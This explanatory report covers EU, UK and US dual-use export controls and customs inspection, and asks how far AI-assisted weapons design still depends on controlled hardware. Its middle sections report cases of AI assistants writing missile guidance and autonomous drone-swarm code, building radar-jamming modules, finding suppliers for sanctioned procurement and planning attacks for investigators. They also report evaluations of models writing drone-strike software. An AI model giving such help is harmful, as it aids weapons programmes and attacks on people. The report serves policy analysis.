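# Export controls, customs inspection and AI-assisted weapons design

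## What are dual-use controls, and what part does customs play?

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They apply to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. *Handbook of best practices for strategic trade control enforcement at ports* (Osborne, 2023), a King's College London guide for port officials, gives the example of a lathe, which a factory can use to make cars or ballistic missiles. Customs officers enforce these laws at the border, alongside their work on import duties, drugs and counterfeit goods.

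AI models can now do part of the engineering work behind conventional weapons, which gives these older laws a new use. Anyone who wants to build a weapon from a design still has to buy, make or smuggle the physical parts. How much export licensing and customs inspection can hinder that person depends on which items need a licence and who along the route can notice something wrong.

### Lists, thresholds and licences

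A control list is a legal list of items that need an export licence. Most entries describe a type of item and set a control threshold, the performance value above which an item of that type is covered. So two pumps may look identical even though only one needs a licence. The licensing authority decides whether to grant a licence mainly by the end use (what the item will ultimately be used for) and the end user (who will have it).

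The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) is the central law for the 27 member states. Its Annex I is the common control list, and any item on it needs a licence, or "authorisation", to leave the EU. E-mailing controlled technology to a recipient outside the EU also counts as an export, even though customs officers don't see the transfer. A buyer in one member state can usually order a listed item from another without a licence, because trade within the EU is mostly free.

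Licences differ in how closely officials examine each sale. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end user or consignee, while a global licence can cover a type of item and several countries. Any exporter who meets the conditions of a general authorisation can use it. One such authorisation covers exports to close partners such as Japan, Canada and the United States, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, an official summary of the regulation.

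The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists 133,470 dual-use authorisations and notifications for 2024, of which 89,388 fell under EU general authorisations and only 18,549 were individual licences. It puts authorised dual-use trade that year at €77.6 billion, about 3% of the EU's goods exports. Authorities reported 487 denials, worth €0.2 billion. The small number of denials is weak evidence about how many dangerous buyers there were, since a buyer who expects a refusal has little reason to let a seller apply, and the seller of an unlisted item normally doesn't need an authorisation.

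### Who writes the lists

Governments agree most of the entries in four informal groups of supplier countries, the multilateral export control regimes:

- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use items, including electronics, sensors and lasers. It dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, rockets and drones, with a focus on those able to carry 500 kg over 300 km, and the technology behind them.
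- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment, and dual-use items that could help a nuclear weapons programme.
- The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could serve chemical or biological weapons.

Wassenaar matters most for conventional weapons. Before its members add a dual-use item to the control list, they consider whether countries outside the group also supply it, whether they can control its export effectively, and whether they can write a clear and objective specification. A component that many factories make does badly on the first two criteria, which helps explain why the lists concentrate on high-performance items.

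The regimes' lists have no legal force of their own. Members apply them through national law, and in the EU through Annex I. Annex I combines the regimes' lists with items from the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Strategic Trade Control*. The UK Government's *UK export control list* (2025) prints a code letter under each entry that comes from an international regime. Bromley and Brockmann, in *A Tale of Two Systems*, contrast the United States, which has a unified set of dual-use controls, with the EU, which legislates centrally and leaves implementation to its member states. Exporters in Lyon and Milan therefore work from the same list but answer to different authorities.

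This arrangement can be slow. The EU's 2024 update, which took effect that November, brought in decisions the regimes had made in 2023. Russia, a Wassenaar member, objected to several new entries that other members proposed in 2022 and 2023. Some of those members then adopted the controls in their own law. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU list that had been held up in the regimes. The most recent update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade-software company AEB.

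### Catch-all controls and EAR99

A list cannot name everything a weapons programme might want. Osborne gives the example of heat-resistant paint for a company linked to ballistic missile manufacture. A catch-all control covers such cases by requiring a licence for an unlisted item because of its known or suspected use or user.

Article 4 of the EU regulation sets out three uses of concern:

1. Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles capable of delivering them.
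2. A military end use in a country under an arms embargo. This includes building the item into military equipment, and also using it to produce, test or maintain such equipment.
3. Parts for military goods that have left a member state without a licence or in breach of one.

An exporter's duties depend on what it knows. It needs a licence if the national authority has told it that an item is or may be meant for one of these uses. If the exporter is aware of such a use without having been told, it must report it to the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Suspicion alone creates a licence requirement only where national law adds one. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) shows that 15 member states and two regions of Belgium have adopted such a rule. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Poland are among the 11 member states that have not.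 The UK retained an earlier version of the article, from *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), and there the Secretary of State gives the notice.

The second use applies only to countries under an arms embargo, so if a workshop elsewhere orders an unlisted component for a home-designed conventional weapon, the sale will usually fall outside Article 4. Article 9 allows member states to control unlisted items for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, but a government must first adopt a measure that fits the case. The European Commission (2026) has begun an overall evaluation of the regulation, partly to identify such shortcomings.

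The other difficulty is a lack of information. An applicant for an individual licence normally has to supply an end-use statement, which says what the item is for and who will use it. The regulation ties this requirement to the licence application, so a company selling an unlisted item has no general duty to obtain a statement. The company may know only what the customer chose to put in the order, which leaves no information to trigger the catch-all control.

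The United States has a comparable system. Its Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 C.F.R. Part 774*, any item that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations but not on that list is designated EAR99. Most consumer goods and low-technology parts are EAR99, and most of them are exported without a licence.

EAR99 classifies only the item, so an EAR99 part may still need a licence if the destination is under embargo or the rules restrict the end user or end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) contains these restrictions, including the rules for the Entity List, a public list of parties who cannot receive specified items without a licence. Under *Title 15* of the federal regulations, exporters must determine for themselves whether each prohibition applies to the planned sale. As in the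 EU, an unlisted part comes under control only if someone connects it with a particular user or purpose.

### One shipment from order to border

Suppose a trading company overseas orders several hundred ordinary power-supply chips from a distributor in an EU country. The distributor is legally the exporter because it holds the contract with the foreign buyer and decides to send the goods out of the EU.

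Its first task is to classify the chip. Staff compare its technical data with the control list, which runs to hundreds of pages. A distributor will often rely on the manufacturer's figures, since the manufacturer knows the part best. Licensing authorities employ technical specialists, but Osborne observes that often only people at the exporter or manufacturer can make the assessment, so officials have to place some trust in them. The chip in this example is not on any control list.

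The distributor then screens the customer. It can search public sanctions lists and ask whether the order makes sense for a business of that size and type. A trading company is itself a warning sign, because it will probably forward the goods to someone not named in the documents. The distributor can ask who that is, but it may have no way to check the answer. It also can't consult the confidential watch lists that authorities compile from intelligence and earlier cases, so its sales staff may not recognize a name that would alarm a licensing officer.

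If the chip were on the list, the distributor would apply for a licence. In the UK procedure Osborne describes, officials first check the end user against sanctions lists and watch lists, then assess the item, consulting expert advisers where necessary. EU authorities must also consider the risk of diversion, in which an item goes to a user or use other than the one declared or permitted. They must check whether another member state has already refused an essentially identical transaction. In the UK, the licensing team tells customs about refusals in case the exporter tries to ship anyway.

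Because the chip is unlisted, none of this happens unless the distributor reports a concern or the authority is already interested in the customer, so the officials with the best information about end users will probably never hear of the sale.

At the border, the distributor or its agent files an export declaration that describes the goods and gives the consignee and a tariff code. An exporter of a listed item must also give customs proof of the licence. Here there is no licence to show, and the declaration would look much the same if the distributor had classified the chip wrongly or lied about it.

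A tariff code does not settle whether a good is controlled. Tariff codes come from the Harmonized System, the international classification that customs authorities use for duties and trade statistics. They group goods by type, but control entries also depend on performance, so one code can cover both controlled and uncontrolled chips. A single control entry can also span several codes. In the EU's restrictions on Russia, the entry for microprocessors corresponds to six tariff codes, each of which also corresponds to entries for other kinds of chip, such as programmable logic devices.

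Official tools have the same limitation. The Joint Research Centre's *Strategic Trade Atlas* maps world trade using tariff codes associated with strategic goods, but acknowledges that those codes also cover many non-strategic items. The EU publishes a table that matches tariff codes to control entries, but AEB notes that it is not legally binding. The Common High Priority List also identifies categories of goods, using 50 tariff codes that the EU, US, UK and Japan consider critical to Russian weapons production. A matching code gives an officer a reason to ask for the technical details that determine whether an item is controlled.

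Customs screens the documents for as much cargo as it can and physically inspects a very small share. Officers compare the description with the control lists, check for a licence and look up the companies involved. Contradictory addresses, vague descriptions or an order that does not fit the buyer can lead them to open a container. X-ray equipment helps little, because the image rarely has enough detail to distinguish controlled items from uncontrolled ones. Osborne contrasts this work with drug enforcement, because a controlled chemical may be travelling lawfully with a licence, while a shipment of heroin is likely to be illegal in any context.

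An officer who is unsure can call an adviser for a quick opinion, or ask the licensing authority for a full assessment, which takes longer. Under the EU regulation, a member state can hold an export if it has relevant information about a possible catch-all case. It must then consult the authority responsible, which has 10 working days to reply, or 30 in exceptional circumstances. If that authority decides not to act, or does not answer, customs must release the goods immediately. In the case of the chips, opening the box will only confirm the declaration, because any problem lies in where the chips go afterwards.

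That next journey may be a re-export, in which the trading company sends the chips on to a third country. The company files a declaration under its own country's law, and the original distributor may hear nothing about it. Customs authorities in transit countries often have very limited or very late access to shipping information, according to *Where there's a will, there's a way*, an article on training by the World Customs Organization. Whether they must stop or inspect controlled goods in transit also depends on national law. Some trading hubs have a full system. The Hong Kong Customs and Excise Department, for instance, examines cargo, verifies licences, collects intelligence and prosecutes offenders.

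Exporting countries keep some control over this stage. US end-use and end-user rules also cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. EU rules apply to brokers who work from the EU and arrange sales between two non-EU countries, and 15 member states have extended those rules to unlisted items. In 2024, the EU's coordination group for dual-use controls was still discussing the re-export of EU goods from non-EU countries.

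Authorities can also audit an exporter after the goods have shipped. Osborne recommends such audits because officials can study the records without holding up a port. Exporters of dual-use items in the EU must keep detailed records for five years, including the end use and end user where they know them. For the power-supply chips, an audit would lead officials to the trading company, but it would lead them to the real customer only if the distributor had learned who that was.

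## What has AI been shown to add to weapons design, and what must still be bought?

AI models have so far given weapons projects software, documents and advice. In the cases that companies, journalists and researchers have published, the people involved still had to find the physical parts themselves. This matters for export controls because motors and sensors from abroad usually go through customs, while code generated on a laptop does not.

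### Six cases on one company's platform

Much of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), by the company's threat intelligence team, covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

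The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and manoeuvres towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound. Claude took the place of human software engineers on the code that steers and stabilises a flying vehicle. The group ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

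The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, though it saw only part of the programme. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude.

Anthropic doesn't say where the rocket came from, only that the onboard computer was a mass-market type. It reports no test of the two more ambitious missiles. A plan can easily specify a range of 2,000 km, but reaching it takes large rocket motors and materials that survive extreme heat. Governments have controlled the trade in both for decades through the Missile Technology Control Regime.

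In one of the Russian cases, a small team, probably freelancers, began work in May 2026 on software for a swarm of explosive drones. They intended the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. The team loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards and tested the swarm in simulation, but Anthropic does not report a flight. Team members said that Russia's Ministry of Defence and two state technology bodies funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic connected nine accounts to the group, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work.

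Two of the Chinese cases look more like office work in a defence industry. One user, whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer, had Claude draft the specification for a system that intercepts torpedoes and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, and act as a hostile expert reviewer between drafts. The other user, whom Anthropic links to Chinese military research institutions, built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. AI saves staff time for people in such positions, who can expect their country's arms industry to supply the hardware.

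In all four cases, according to Anthropic, the users already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it. The cases therefore show AI speeding up existing projects, but they are weak evidence that it can help people without hardware or expertise start one. Anthropic also chose its most notable finds to publish, and it can detect only what people do on its own platform. The user who wrote the air-defence software, for example, was also running another model on an internal network, where no developer could monitor it.

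In the second Russian case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for dual-use goods, probably for customers in the Russian government and defence industry. The goods included German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand wafers for space-grade solar cells, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude searched for suppliers and drafted requests for quotes in three languages. Together with software that operates a web browser, it also collected prices for about 40 items per tender, which would take a clerk a long time. Anthropic found this misuse especially hard to spot because each request looked mundane.

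The manager acknowledged in briefings to a director that European controls blocked direct supply. The search continued, but it now required finding intermediaries instead of simply placing an order. Anthropic saw correspondence about one order that had supposedly already shipped, but it does not report which goods, if any, reached a weapons factory.

The remaining Chinese user, who claimed to lead a three-person team of defence intelligence writers, collected public information about high-power microwave weapons, which can disable drones. The user wanted to copy a foreign weapon, develop countermeasures and compare it with Chinese systems. Knowing what the weapon does was evidently not enough, because even with an AI research assistant the user spent many sessions trying to identify one microwave-generating device inside it and the company that makes the device.

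### Drone software in simulation

Misuse cases show what people tried to do with a model, but they can't show how good the model was at it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, studied that question in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). It asked four Anthropic models and one from a Chinese competitor to write flight software for a simulated four-rotor drone.

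Each model got a written brief, a programming workspace and a fixed number of launches, usually 12. It wrote the code and flew the drone. After each flight it received the kind of data a human engineer would collect from a test, and it revised the code before the next launch. Conditions varied between launches so that a model couldn't memorise one scenario, and every model faced the same set of variations.

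In the first test, the drone had to hit a vehicle using a camera and basic motion and height sensors. The nine settings ranged from a brightly coloured parked car to vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. Each model made five trials of 12 launches in each setting, for a total of 540 launches.

| Model | Hits on a bright, parked car | Hits on a car at road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
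|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The overall figures combine fairly good results on easy targets with almost no success on hard ones. When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, only Opus 5 hit it at all, on 8% of launches. No model coped consistently with camouflage, evasion or decoys.

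The second test was to drop a payload on a target. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 almost always landed it within five metres of a stationary target. When the target weaved in gusty wind, Opus 5 managed this on 28% of flights and no other model did so on more than 7%. In the third test, the drone had to reach a destination while its satellite positioning might fail or give false readings. Every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route with a clean signal. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 finished within five metres on about a third of flights. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, with aggressive false signals.

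Kimi K3 matters more than its scores suggest because it is an open-weight model, so its developer, Moonshot AI, cannot supervise people who download it and run it on their own machines. K3 did poorly at hitting vehicles, but it placed 83% of its payload drops within five metres of a stationary target. For the simplest tasks, then, a builder doesn't have to rely on a model that a company can switch off.

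The simulation was easier than reality in that its scenery was much simpler than a real landscape, but harder in that the drone's camera was worse than some that armies already use. The models also had no internet access and no human partner, which is why Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound. Anthropic did not measure how much better people do with a model than without one.

The tests also gave every model a complete simulated aircraft, so the scores don't reflect supply problems such as late or incorrect parts. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation. It expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint "for now", and it leaves to future research whether AI helps people get around shortages, for instance by replacing one part with another.

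In *Project Pilot*, a separate experiment with a real drone, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had models write software meant to make an off-the-shelf drone find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs split the job into five tasks and compared 15 models from three developers with a solution its own staff had written with AI help. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat that solution on four tasks in its best runs, but on only three on average.

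It was weak at building a map of the office from video. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference software did, but it could not get from one room to another, and it once flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The drone was not an obstacle because anyone can buy one. For a small surveillance aircraft of this sort, the hard part was still the software, and the models were improving quickly.

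### A reporter builds a drone

Most of Anthropic's weapons cases involved trained people. Matt Smith, a freelance reporter with what he calls rudimentary cyber skills, wanted to know whether an untrained person could do the same. In *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), he describes using instructions from four popular AI assistants to try to build a drone that could find and attack a target on its own, with chalk in place of explosives.

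His first difficulty was getting the parts. The $1,500 kits he wanted were out of stock, and a more expensive one from China had not arrived after a month. He ended up buying dozens of components from different sellers, using shopping lists from the chatbots. One component was a small computer for AI tasks that he found online for $250. A Ukrainian general had claimed that the same product guided Russian attack drones.

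Assembly was worse, because Smith had to learn to solder and the wiring diagrams he needed were wrong or didn't exist. A chatbot could not detect that he had put one of a dozen wires in the wrong place. He hired a young man who knew about circuits, then took advice from drone specialists in Africa and South Asia, and finally paid a local expert to interpret what the African specialist had told him. The software went much faster, and in one day he had code that could recognise and track a type of moving target.

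In late July, after several crashes, the drone flew a programmed route by itself. Its software handled latitude and longitude correctly but not altitude, so it came back to within a few feet of its launch site and smashed into the ground.

This was one person's attempt, and an experienced hobbyist would probably have avoided many of the mistakes, but it shows what caused the delays. Ordinary retail supply problems and a lack of practical skill slowed Smith down, and he dealt with both by spending money. He doesn't report any trouble with a licence or with customs, though he doesn't say why the Chinese kit never arrived. He expects a similar attempt to succeed within a few years.

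### Accounts from Boko Haram

Armed groups have other ways of getting hardware. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy studied Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria, whose two main factions both use AI. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in the north-east of the country, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Cambridge published her report, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

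The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons, help design explosive devices and review missions afterwards. One of them, quoted in ADF Magazine, compared AI to "a human robot". The leadership set up dedicated teams and restricted who could use the technology, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026). Many analysts had assumed that jihadist groups were slow to adopt AI and used it mostly for propaganda.

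Juelich (2026) conducted the interviews for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* in summer 2025 and early 2026. The interviewees had all left the group by then, so they were describing older models than the ones Anthropic tested. Their accounts are good evidence that fighters used AI and valued it, but they can't show whether AI made a device work better, because nobody could compare it with one the same people had made without AI.

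Members also used AI to identify military material they had seized. For a group that captures its equipment, a chatbot that explains unfamiliar weapons can be more useful than one that designs new ones. Export controls can do little at that stage because the equipment is already in the country.

Attack planning can bypass border controls too. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November 2026. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each planned an attack in the United States for the office's investigators in less than 12 hours. Two of the chatbots planned how to build and use a homemade bomb, and the other two planned attacks on the electrical grid with drones or firearms. One plan had the attacker buy supplies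 from a shop on the way, which would not require an export licence.

### How much of this help was already available?

Hobbyists and students were flying drones on free autopilot software long before chatbots could write usable code, and plenty of bomb-making manuals were already online. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says a would-be attacker can fairly easily find such information without AI. He doubts that AI will make attacks more successful, because success depends on many other things. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly describes the expected effect as "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

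The evidence on drones partly supports the sceptics. The Yemen group built its flight software on an open-source autopilot, and Anthropic acknowledges that known algorithms exist for every task in its office experiment. Some of the AI work was also already public. A year before Anthropic's report, Burke (2025), an electrical engineer at the University of California, Irvine, published *Robot builds a robot's brain*. The paper described a drone control station whose code came entirely from an AI model, and demonstrated it with a real drone in flight.

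Someone still has to adapt free software to a particular machine and job. An engineer is normally paid to do this work, but the Yemen group gave it to Claude. Adam Hadley, director of the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, acknowledged to DW that a determined person will eventually find most information. He thinks the models make this faster and easier, and that a chatbot can coach someone through a problem in a way that a manual cannot.

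This probably saves time for a team that already has good engineers. Someone like Smith may gain more, because he might never have produced the tracking code by himself, but it is hard to say how much more. A fair test would give two groups of similar builders the same parts and the same free software, and give only one group an AI model. Neither Anthropic nor Juelich made that comparison.

Parts are worth examining even if the sceptics are entirely right. Free autopilots have been available for years, yet homemade guided weapons are still rare outside wars, so something other than software must have been stopping people. They may have lacked the parts or the practical skill, or few people may have wanted to build one. If the sceptics are wrong, more people will reach the point of needing parts.

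### What the builder still needs

Working flight code can be copied for free, but every additional weapon needs another set of components. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts Ukraine's drone production for 2026 at up to six million. If all of those had four rotors, manufacturers would need 24 million motors, and a disruption to the motor supply would soon become a military problem. Smith needed four motors and some spares. A licence requirement that slows down a factory may only be a nuisance to someone building one drone.

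Testing also uses up hardware. Smith took several sets of spare propellers to his last flight because earlier crashes had ruined so many. Simulation can save some hardware by letting a builder correct mistakes before they destroy a prototype, so AI-written simulation software may reduce the number of parts a project needs. It can't remove the need for parts altogether. Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces hardware tests for equipment that has to work on a battlefield, and the Yemen group discovered at least one problem only when it fired a rocket.

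A builder who can't buy a part may try to make it. That takes machine tools, suitable materials and someone who knows how to use them, and a language model can't do the physical work. Some machine tools are dual-use items, like the lathe in Osborne's example, so export controls on the tool can matter even when the finished part isn't on any control list.

Smith bought hardware from online shops, Boko Haram seized some of its equipment, and the Chinese users could turn to a domestic arms industry. In these cases, only the procurement manager in Moscow is known to have run into export controls, while looking for European-made goods for Russian customers. Someone building with parts as ordinary as Smith's might never encounter the controls.

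## Which power electronics, lasers and precision components are controlled?

Matt Smith built his drone from ordinary retail parts, but a more ambitious project may need items on government export control lists. Three classes of these items matter for conventional weapons: power electronics, high-energy lasers, and precision components such as bearings and navigation sensors. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) puts machine tools and bearings in Category 2 (materials processing), electronics in Category 3, lasers and sensors in Category 6, and navigation equipment in Category 7. The EU list has the same ten categories.

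In all three classes, the lists cover the high-performance end of a much larger civilian trade. The lasers on the lists overlap a good deal with those that suit a weapon. The overlap is small for power electronics, because a drone or missile runs mostly on the same converters and transistors as a washing machine.

### Power electronics

Power electronics change electricity from one form to another and switch it on and off. A voltage regulator keeps the voltage supplied to a chip steady, an inverter turns direct current from a battery into alternating current for a motor, and a power transistor is a fast electrical switch used in both.

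Guided weapons contain many such parts. Conflict Armament Research, a UK organisation that examines weapons recovered from war zones and traces where their parts came from, published its findings from Ukraine with the export-control consultant David Hayes. Their report, *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), describes a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered near Kyiv in August 2024. The missile held almost 800 intact components, including 71 voltage converters, some in the infrared camera and some in the satellite-navigation unit.

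The control lists concentrate on more specialised power electronics. The December 2025 edition of the UK list (UK government, 2025) covers capacitors that release stored energy very quickly, power supplies that hold a high voltage or current steady for hours, and frequency changers that control the speed of a motor precisely. It also covers very fast high-voltage switches and generators of short, strong pulses.

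Most of these entries combine several thresholds. A direct-current supply, for instance, needs a licence only if it reaches a set voltage, current and stability at the same time. A related entry covers software that raises a frequency changer's performance to the listed level, because a manufacturer can sell the same hardware with more or less of its capacity unlocked.

All of these entries come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Governments wrote them to hinder nuclear weapons programmes, and they do little to hinder someone building a drone. The missile regime contributed an entry for thermal batteries, which stay inert until heat activates them and then work once. That entry covers batteries designed or modified for a rocket or drone with a range above 300 km, regardless of the battery's performance, so the exporter has to know the history of the design.

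Another entry covers semiconductor power switches and diodes, which are more common in everyday engineering. It exempts switches built into equipment designed for civil cars, railways or aircraft. Without that exemption, manufacturers of electric vehicles and trains would have to deal with licensing for components their products routinely contain. The list also exempts powerful magnets shipped as part of a hospital MRI scanner. Governments accept the export of these capable parts because the machines containing them have an obvious civilian purpose.

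General-purpose converters, regulators and transistors mostly need no export licence. Between February 2022 and April 2025, Conflict Armament Research sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests about parts it had found in Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. Companies and governments often replied that no export control had applied to the part when the manufacturer sold it. Some of the US-made electronics were unlisted (EAR99) items.

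Phone chargers, lifts, solar installations and electric cars all need power converters, and a distributor may sell the same transistor to hundreds of customers. If every order for an ordinary transistor needed a licence, officials would spend most of their time on harmless sales.

The EU's November 2026 update to its control list added semiconductor power switches to an entry for electronic components, according to AEB. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update implemented 2025 decisions by the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, along with some further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar.

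Wassenaar's members had finished their year's work at a meeting in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). EU exporters therefore worked from the old list for almost another year. The UK's regulations were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to the official notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). Such a delay matters little for machines that change once a decade, but it matters more for electronics because they change much faster.

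### Laser weapons and industrial lasers

Governments divide lasers between two lists. Munitions lists cover goods made for military use, including complete laser weapons and the parts specially designed for them. Dual-use lists cover the lasers that factories, hospitals and laboratories buy. Global Affairs Canada's *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2024) includes both, as Group 1 (dual-use) and Group 2 (munitions).

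A complete laser weapon is hard to mistake for anything else, so the difficult licensing decisions concern lasers with civilian uses. Besides the laser, a weapon needs equipment to track a target, hold the beam on one small area and control when it fires, as Karr and Trebes (2024) explain in *The new laser weapons*. They count 21 laser weapons in service with the US military, with average powers from a few watts, which only interfere with sensors, to 60 kilowatts.

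Power alone is a poor guide to whether an industrial laser could serve in a weapon. Factories commonly process metal with fibre lasers, which generate light inside a glass fibre, and some exceed 20 kilowatts. Most of the very powerful ones are multimode, meaning the light comes out as a mixture of patterns and spreads as it travels. The spreading doesn't matter when the metal is close to the laser.

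Over several kilometres, however, little of a multimode laser's light would hit the target. Military engineers therefore measure "power in the bucket", the fraction of a laser's output that falls within a small circle at the target's distance. The best high-energy lasers put about two-thirds of their power there. Single-mode fibre lasers, which have a much cleaner beam, are also sold commercially, and Karr and Trebes regard them as excellent candidates for weapons. A control list based only on power would cover many harmless cutting machines and put too little weight on beam quality.

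The older Wassenaar controls specified lasers by individual type, which made them complex and confusing, and they did not fit new technologies such as fibre lasers well. In late 2006 members amended the controls to concentrate on beam performance, according to Laser Focus World's *Are controls on exports of high-power lasers hurting U.S. manufacturers?* (2008). Exporters now look at properties such as wavelength, output power, how well the beam focuses, and whether it is continuous or pulsed.

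A US manufacturers' association had begun pressing for new wording in 2001, so the change took about five years. The new wording made the controls more durable, because the existing entry already covers a new kind of laser if it has the same beam as an old one, and governments don't have to agree on a new name. But a fixed threshold becomes stricter over time without anyone deciding that it should, because more ordinary industrial products cross it as they improve.

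One example is the pulsed green laser, which manufacturers use to make solar cells and microelectronics and to process glass. A laser that fires more pulses per second works faster but needs more power. In December 2022, Wassenaar members raised the threshold from 50 to 80 watts for high-powered pulsed green lasers that cannot be tuned to other colours. *Updating laser export control regulations* (O'Bryan, 2023) describes how this change came about. O'Bryan is director of government affairs at SPIE, an international optics society that lobbied for it.

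The proposal started with companies that had lost business. SPIE, which chaired the Commerce Department's technical advisory committee on sensors and instruments, worked with them and with US officials on a text. It also co-led Wassenaar's laser working group with Spectaris, a German industry association. Industry therefore had a large part in drafting the new threshold, but all the member governments had to agree before it could be adopted.

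A second change that December concerned small semiconductor lasers for lidar, which lets a car measure the distance to objects around it. The entry that covered these lasers could not accommodate the higher power limit the industry wanted. SPIE first had to get a wavelength boundary moved, which put the lasers under a different entry, before it could ask for a higher limit there. Luminar, a lidar company that worked on the proposal, said its engineers could already demonstrate about five times the new limit.

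The industry mainly argues that the rules punish the wrong sellers. According to O'Bryan, several Chinese companies already made green lasers above the old threshold, and China is not a member of Wassenaar. A buyer who did not want to wait for an American or German licence could order from one of them. Some exporters told Laser Focus World in 2008 that the paperwork took three to six months, and that delay alone could lose a sale.

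US laser makers had made a similar argument in 2006, when the government proposed extra restrictions on sales to China for military use. Their association pointed out that Chinese companies already sold three of the four general types of laser in the proposal. It predicted that the Chinese armed forces would buy from those companies or from other countries, and that American companies would lose jobs. The government adopted the rule as proposed. Jim Hardaway, who worked for a lighting company in China, told the magazine that one Chinese manufacturer routinely produced 150-watt lasers with good beams, although he conceded that quality still lagged.

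The security case for controlling lasers is that a good industrial laser can be much the same as one for a weapon. Martin Seifert, then president of the American fibre maker Nufern, complained about the controls but also worried about what other countries would do without them. He thought optical fibre was especially easy to copy and had high potential for military use. He said American companies had sold millions of dollars' worth of fibre-making equipment to buyers all over the world after the telecommunications boom collapsed. Later controls on finished lasers would not recover that equipment.

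Neither O'Bryan nor Laser Focus World gives the government's side in any detail. O'Bryan was describing a success for the society that employs her, and the magazine article is an opinion column whose author wrote to the Commerce Department for weeks without getting a reply. Their best evidence is that comparable Chinese lasers were on sale. The Chinese armed forces could buy those at home, so it is doubtful that the old threshold kept such lasers from them.

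It is weaker evidence that the threshold had no use. Licensing lets officials refuse one customer while approving the rest. China received 25% of EU dual-use exports by value in 2024, more than any other destination, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). So a licence requirement does not close a market, though it adds cost and delay. When Wassenaar members raise a threshold, the authorities no longer see the sales that have stopped needing a licence. Losing that information could matter more for a small group without a laser industry behind it than for China, provided that the group would otherwise have bought from a company in a member country.

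### Machine tools, bearings and navigation sensors

Machine tools cut and shape metal. A workshop that owns a good one can make parts for years without importing them. Car factories, aircraft companies and medical implant makers buy these tools.

Most of the listed machines are numerically controlled, meaning a computer guides the cutting. The thresholds are based on how accurately a machine returns to the same position and how many axes, or directions of movement, it can coordinate at once. More axes let it cut a complicated curved surface in one operation. These measures suit a control list fairly well because they describe what the machine can make, and manufacturers already state them in their documents.

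In Canada's guide, the main entry covers machines that can be equipped with numerical control, so leaving out the controller doesn't exempt them. An exporter whose machine both turns and mills must check it against each relevant entry, and adding a 3D-printing function to a controlled machine doesn't exempt it. Separate entries cover machines for gears, machines that finish lenses and mirrors, systems for measuring finished parts, and software that coordinates a machine's axes.

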